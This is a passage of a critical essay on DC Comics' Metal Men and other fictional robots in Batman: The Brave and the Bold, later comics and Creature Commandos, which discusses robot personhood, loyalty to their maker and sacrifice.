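A better test is the second question, whether the robots could stop being loyal to Magnus, their maker, and refuse him if he gave them good reason. They did refuse him in the 1964 comic, and Red Tornado's son also refused his maker, with much worse results. In "Clash of the Metal Men!", Magnus is kind to the robots and the rescue is right, so what he would want, what they want and what they ought to do are the same. The word "independent" in the wiki's account of the responsometer suggests that they could refuse him, but the recorded plot never requires them to try.

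The Gas Gang worked for Magnus and betrayed him, which shows that they had a choice, though they used it badly. The Metal Men stay loyal throughout, which makes them more likeable but is weaker evidence that they are free.

Batman seems to recognize the Metal Men as allies straight away. None of the summaries mentions any suspicion like that he showed in the comics of 1967 and 1982, but this is only weak evidence that he had none, because a synopsis of two or three sentences could easily omit a moment of doubt. He also uses Iron's body as electrical equipment to escape from the cage. That need not be disrespectful, because the Metal Men use their own bodies as tools all the time, and Iron is helping to free himself. Magnus's habit of saving files on Platinum is more awkward. It may be a sign of trust, but it also treats her like a hard drive, and the wiki does not record whether he asked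 her.

### Who dies in the episode

The Metal Men are damaged badly enough to need new bodies, which Magnus provides. As in the comics, this counts as an injury. The same is true for the Gas Gang when Batman throws the torch and destroys their robot bodies. Their minds survive in the cloud, and Magnus could in principle have built them new containers, as he does for his own team.

The Batplane explosion is different because it leaves nothing to rebuild. If the six scientists were persons in their human bodies, and they could still think and make plans after becoming gas, then Batman kills six people. He may not have meant to merge the gases when he used the torch, since one account calls the merging unintentional, but he deliberately set the aircraft to self-destruct.

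He has a strong defence. The deadly cloud is chasing him and the others, and the gang have just tried to cause a catastrophe for money. Killing them to stop the attack would be much easier to justify than the first attempt to shut down Red Tornado's son. It would still be a killing, though, and the recorded ending does not treat it as one. In the summaries, Batman destroys the gang and saves Magnus, with no mention of regret from anyone. In "Hail the Tornado Tyrant!", by contrast, Red Tornado wept for the son he had destroyed.

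Magnus's reaction is the strangest part. He was so shaken when he first believed his colleagues had died that he considered giving up his work, yet after they actually die in front of him, he goes home to repair his robots. By then, though, he has learned what they were planning, and they have lowered him into a volcano. He may also express sorrow in dialogue that the summaries omit. If not, Pugsley seems to have relied on the gang's new form to keep the ending light. An exploding cloud leaves no bodies, and young viewers of a TV-G programme may not think of it as six people.

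This breaks with Kanigher's and Beechen's habit of mourning robots that had an inner life. The Gas Gang plainly have an inner life, and they were once human. They lose the viewer's sympathy because of how they behave, and the episode hardly addresses what they are.

### Reception

Before the episode aired, LEEE777 was delighted by a clip and some pictures and hoped for a feature film. The most detailed response after the broadcast is a review at The World's Finest by someone who had never heard of the Metal Men. The reviewer had worried about seeing Aquaman again, but thought the teaser was one of the best in the series because it unexpectedly continued the Starro story, which the writers resolved later that season. The reviewer especially enjoyed the starfish that takes over a dolphin's mind.

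The reviewer thought the fight with Chemo was easily the weakest part. It seemed odd for Batman to face Chemo alone after nearly dying from its poison, and the scene was too convenient a way to bring in the Metal Men. The complaint is fair. Batman might have an antidote by now, as the reviewer suggests, but viewers have to supply that explanation themselves. Chemo's history as an enemy of the Metal Men gives the scene some purpose for readers of the comics, but it would have meant nothing to a newcomer.

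The reviewer also found the robots' joining with Batman odd and "a bit too convenient", though not bad in the end. It has more merit as storytelling. The Gas Gang are human minds who have combined their metal bodies, and the heroes respond by joining a human to six robots, which requires Batman and the robots to trust each other completely. If Pugsley intended the parallel, he could have prepared for it earlier, because it evidently came across as a sudden trick. The reviewer enjoyed everything else after Chemo was gone, especially the introductions of the two teams and their battle, and highly recommended the episode to both fans and newcomers.

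## Robot heroes after the episode, 2010 to 2026

Two weeks after "Clash of the Metal Men!", the Metal Men returned to *The Brave and the Bold*, disguised as their maker's clothes. They appeared again that September, and in November the series introduced two other robots, G.I. Robot and Proto, who each risk destruction to save people.

### Two return visits

"The Super-Batman of Planet X!" went online on 12 February 2010 and reached American television on 26 March. In the teaser, Magnus poses as a dealer in rare metals, with Batman disguised as his criminal partner, Matches Malone. Their customer, the alien gangster Kanjar Ro, suspects a trap. Magnus gives himself away, and his outfit, which is made up of Metal Men, attacks. *The Super Batman of Planet X!* on the Batman: the Brave and the Bold Wiki lists Gold as Magnus's gold teeth, Mercury as a medallion, Tin as a cloak, and Platinum and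 Iron as the briefcase. It also lists Iron as the boots and leaves out Lead, so the boots are presumably Lead.

Andrew's review, *The Super-Batman of Planet X!*, describes this appearance as an enjoyable dessert after the robots' own episode. Viewers learn more about Magnus than about the robots. He bungles his part, finds the mission more exciting than three days in the lab and asks for another, and Batman tells him he will get back to him. The review's cast list credits only Mercury and Platinum among the robots, so the other four probably have no lines.

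The Metal Men have a larger part in "The Siege of Starro! Part Two", which aired on 24 September 2010. The network's synopsis, included with Andrew's review, *The Siege of Starro! Part 2*, calls them Batman's "back-up". The Faceless Hunter, a servant of the alien starfish Starro, forces the hero B'wana Beast to fuse Starro's parasites into one huge creature that drains the life from anyone it touches. According to DC Fandom's *Starro (The Brave and the Bold)*, Batman sends the hero Booster Gold to get the Metal Men because they should be immune. But Starro has foreseen this and taken control of Magnus, who has reprogrammed the robots to serve it.

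After a short fight, Magnus recovers and the robots return to normal. The creature still outmatches them, so they merge into Alloy, a form that first appeared in the 1996 comic *Kingdom Come*. The Hunter has been using the creature to plant giant tuning forks that will shake the planet apart, and Alloy becomes the last fork. B'wana Beast separates the creature into its parts, and the effort kills him.

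Andrew was surprised by how much the Metal Men had to do, though most of it is using their powers. Lex Lang voices both Gold and Alloy, the team's merged form. That might mean Gold stays in charge when they merge, but actors often voice more than one character in this series. The recorded plot includes no explanation of what happens to the six personalities in one body.

The reprogramming is more relevant to personhood. When Magnus turned cruel in the 1964 comic, the robots locked him up. Here they can't refuse, because he changes what they want. Starro does much the same to humans by attaching parasites to their faces, so the reprogramming alone doesn't make the robots seem like mere machines. But a human's mind recovers as soon as the parasite comes off, while the robots seem to need someone to restore theirs.

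DC used a similar idea in *Justice League: Generation Lost* #10 and #11 that November and December. The villain Maxwell Lord reprograms the Metal Men to believe they are humans in a magical world, and they attack a team of heroes they mistake for monsters.

### Proto and the Bat-Robots

"The Plague of the Prototypes!", written by Dean Stefan, aired on 5 November 2010. In the teaser, Batman fights in the Second World War beside Sgt. Rock, an infantry hero from DC's war comics, and G.I. Robot, a mechanical soldier. Andrew, in *Plague of the Prototypes!*, thinks the battle is D-Day. G.I. Robot throws himself on a landmine soon after he appears.

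In the main story, Batman leaves Gotham City to his Bat-Robots while he and Green Arrow chase aliens. Batman: the Brave and the Bold Wiki's *Bat-Robots* describes six robots that look like Batman and make wisecracks like his. The crime boss Black Mask reprograms them. They defeat Batman, steal nuclear explosives and take on the False Face Society, although Andrew describes that group as Black Mask's own henchmen. Black Mask then straps a bomb to each robot, gives five of them specific targets and lets the sixth choose one at random.

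Batman turns to his dog, Ace the Bat-Hound, and to Proto, an early Bat-Robot he had left unused. Proto is hulking, clumsy and childlike. Adam West, who played Batman on television in the 1960s, voices him.

Proto destroys three of the walking bombs, including one at the Gotham State Building. Batman and Ace stop two more, which are heading for the subway and police headquarters. The sixth lands in a crowded street, where Black Mask uses an override to detonate it immediately, and Proto flies it into the sky. He survives, according to the wiki, though the act looks like a fatal sacrifice. Andrew writes that Proto sacrifices himself, "but not really". Afterwards, Batman rebuilds and reprograms the robots.

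The Bat-Robots' jokes give them a personality of sorts, but it is Batman's and doesn't affect what they do. Whoever controls their software decides their aims, and the wiki's account gives no sign that any of them resists. Proto is worse at the job, but his kindness affects how he acts.

The plot does not establish that Proto's character protected him from Black Mask, who may not have known about a robot in storage. The Metal Men have plenty of character too, yet Magnus had rewritten their minds only six weeks earlier. A robot with a character has more to lose from being reprogrammed, but does not seem any harder to reprogram.

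Batman's conduct is hard to defend. He had warned Red Tornado against creating life in a laboratory, and Andrew calls the new episode a "slap in the face to continuity". Batman could reply that the Bat-Robots are only equipment, but that would not apply to Proto. Andrew also asks why Gotham would need Batman if he has a robot army. The plot partly answers this, since the robots are only as trustworthy as whoever programs them.

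### Can a sacrifice count if the robot comes back?

Andrew thought G.I. Robot's death fell flat because the series had already destroyed Red Tornado three or four times, so viewers knew a sentient robot could be rebuilt. He suspected the scene was meant to make Proto's later sacrifice more moving, and thought it failed at that too.

This is a reasonable complaint about suspense, but it is weaker as a judgement on the robots' courage, which depends on what they stand to lose and what they expect to happen.

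A destroyed robot loses less if it wakes with its memories. Red Tornado kept his when he woke at Christmas, and he could describe the feeling he had just before he exploded. The Metal Men's record is mixed, since Magnus's first attempt to replace them, in 1962, produced robots that were not the same individuals. In a later *Batman Beyond* comic, Magnus destroys their bodies to keep them from a research organisation and gives their responsometers to people he trusts. Decades later, the robots work again, and an elderly Bruce Wayne persuades them to continue Magnus's dream of protecting Earth.

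In each successful case, some part of the original robot survives. A landmine might leave G.I. Robot as far beyond repair as Gold was in the 1993 comic, and a nuclear bomb would probably leave nothing of Proto.

It also matters whether the robot expects to return. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is no less brave if it turns out to be a dud, but someone who knows he will be repaired risks only pain and perhaps some lost memories. G.I. Robot fights in the 1940s, long before anyone rebuilt Red Tornado, and Andrew mentions no promise of repair. Proto has no obvious reason to expect to survive either.

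The objection is stronger against the Metal Men because they have some reason to expect repair, though Magnus was a prisoner when they went into the volcano to rescue him.

### Runaway weapons

DC restarted its fictional universe in 2011, and DCU Guide's *Metal Men (Prime Earth)* dates the team's first appearance in the new universe to *Justice League* #28, in April 2014. In this version, the military asks Magnus for a rescue team that can enter toxic environments. He builds one, then learns the military wants to use the robots as assassins. The robots flee and hide in his apartment. When Chemo attacks, they defend Magnus and apparently die, but they reappear later in an issue of *Swamp Thing*.

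By running away from the military, the Metal Men reject the purpose their sponsors have for them, which the Bat-Robots never do. This is a clearer refusal than anything the Metal Men do in the television series. But they have not defied Magnus, because he does not want them to be assassins either.

The government tries again in *Legends of Tomorrow*, a 2016 anthology. It considers the Metal Men a public danger and wants to destroy them, but it also builds six new robots as part of a plan to recover the originals as assassins. The new team, made from aluminium, copper, lithium, magnesium, silicon and zirconium, does not survive the conflict.

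In *Justice League: Gods and Monsters*, a 2015 animated film set in an alternate universe, Magnus himself misuses his robots. Platinum poses as his wife and Tin serves as his butler. Three others imitate the powers of that world's Superman, Batman and Wonder Woman to frame them for murder.

Writer Dan DiDio and artist Shane Davis began a twelve-issue *Metal Men* series in 2019. In it, Magnus tires of making Metal Men, falls in love with a woman and leaves the robots to fend for themselves. Nth Metal Man then joins them. According to AIPT's *DC Preview*, in issue #11 they are trapped in the Dark Multiverse, where they meet other versions of themselves who are old friends of Nth Metal Man.

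AIPT's *DC Preview* (2020) includes publicity for the last issue, which raises the question of whether anything else in the world can give the Metal Men "purpose" and promises answers to Tina's questions for Magnus. Advertising copy is weak evidence of how DiDio handled either subject, but it suggests that the Metal Men need more than the purpose their maker gave them.

### The trial of G.I. Robot

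G.I. Robot got a much longer story in *Creature Commandos*, James Gunn's adult animated series about imprisoned monsters the US government sends on missions. Its third episode, "Cheers to the Tin Man", came out on 12 December 2024. Sean Gunn voices the robot and Alan Tudyk voices Magnus.

Pop Heist's *‘Creature Commandos’ Episode 3 Recap* gives the fullest account. During the Second World War, G.I. Robot saves Sgt. Rock's unit, Easy Company, by gunning down the Germans who ambushed it. Afterwards the men toast him in a bar with the words of the episode's title. Wilding (2024) observes in *CREATURE COMMANDOS Episode 3 Spoiler Recap* that he clearly feels accepted.

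He spends the following decades hoping to feel that way again. In the 1960s, he appears on a television show, begins to suspect the host is a Nazi, and flops. The government then lends him to Magnus, who wants to study him and build what Comics Beat quotes as "the next wave of automatons". The diagrams in the laboratory show the Metal Men's symbols. G.I. Robot only wants to rejoin Easy Company and kill more Nazis.

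G.I. Robot ends up gathering dust in a display of military antiques until a collector, Sam Fitzgibbons, takes him home. Fitzgibbons looks after him and eventually takes him to meet some friends. G.I. Robot asks whether there will be another toast, and Fitzgibbons says yes. The friends turn out to be members of a neo-Nazi club, and he kills 32 people.

The authorities charge G.I. Robot, and he is found guilty and goes to prison. Like the Metal Men's arrest in 1967, this treats him as a person, which is more than Red Tornado's son received. But the recognition is lopsided, because he is punished as a person after decades of being lent out and displayed like equipment.

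In the present, G.I. Robot fights for the government against the followers of the sorceress Circe. He asks his commander, Rick Flag Sr., whether they are Nazis. Flag says they are, and G.I. Robot slaughters them. Flag can direct him through his single-minded hatred of Nazis, without reprogramming him. Circe then blows him apart. His teammate Nina Mazursky finds his head, which tells her what a beautiful day it has been and begins the old toast, but loses power before finishing it.

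In the last scene of the season, released on 9 January 2025, he returns in a far larger body and tells the team's new leader that he is the same inside. Pop Heist notes that Sean Gunn voices him again. Diedrich Bader, the Batman of *The Brave and the Bold*, voices one of his new teammates, King Shark.

Nina dies in the same episode. Comic Book Club's *‘Creature Commandos’ Finale Kills One Major Character* (2025) jokes that she might return as a "fish-robot" and expects G.I. Robot "to get destroyed, and rebuilt again". Andrew's objection applies here too, but G.I. Robot's farewell to Nina doesn't suggest he expected to come back. Next time he will know he can be rebuilt, so he may be giving up less if he sacrifices himself again.

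Perry (2026) reports in *David Harbour Confirms DCU Return as Frankenstein Is Happening in 2027* that the second season of *Creature Commandos* will premiere in 2027. Lealos (2026) reports in *Creature Commandos Adds Community Star for Monstrous Season 2 Role* that plans for the season remain in place even though Gunn is leaving the DC Universe.

### Plans for a film

Nerdist's *CREATURE COMMANDOS Episode 3 Opens the Door For DC Comics’ Metal Men* took Magnus's appearance as a sign that the team exists, or soon will, in Gunn's shared universe. But Dean Lorey, who runs the series, told Comics Beat that fans should not read too much into the inclusion of particular characters. Gunn has called the Metal Men a longtime favourite, and he admits that *Super-Robots*, a comic he drew at eight, was a rip-off of them, so Gunn's departure probably makes a Metal Men project less likely.

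Barry Sonnenfeld, the director of *Men in Black*, was discussing a live-action Metal Men film with Warner Bros. in 2012. A separate animated film was reported in December 2021, with Ron Clements and John Musker, the directors of Disney's *The Little Mermaid* and *Aladdin*, attached and Celeste Ballard as co-writer. After Warner reorganised its DC films under DC Studios, Comics Beat called it "safe to assume" that the animated film was no longer in development. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in an entry updated in May 2025, says the film "seems to be indefinitely delayed". Neither source cites a studio announcement.
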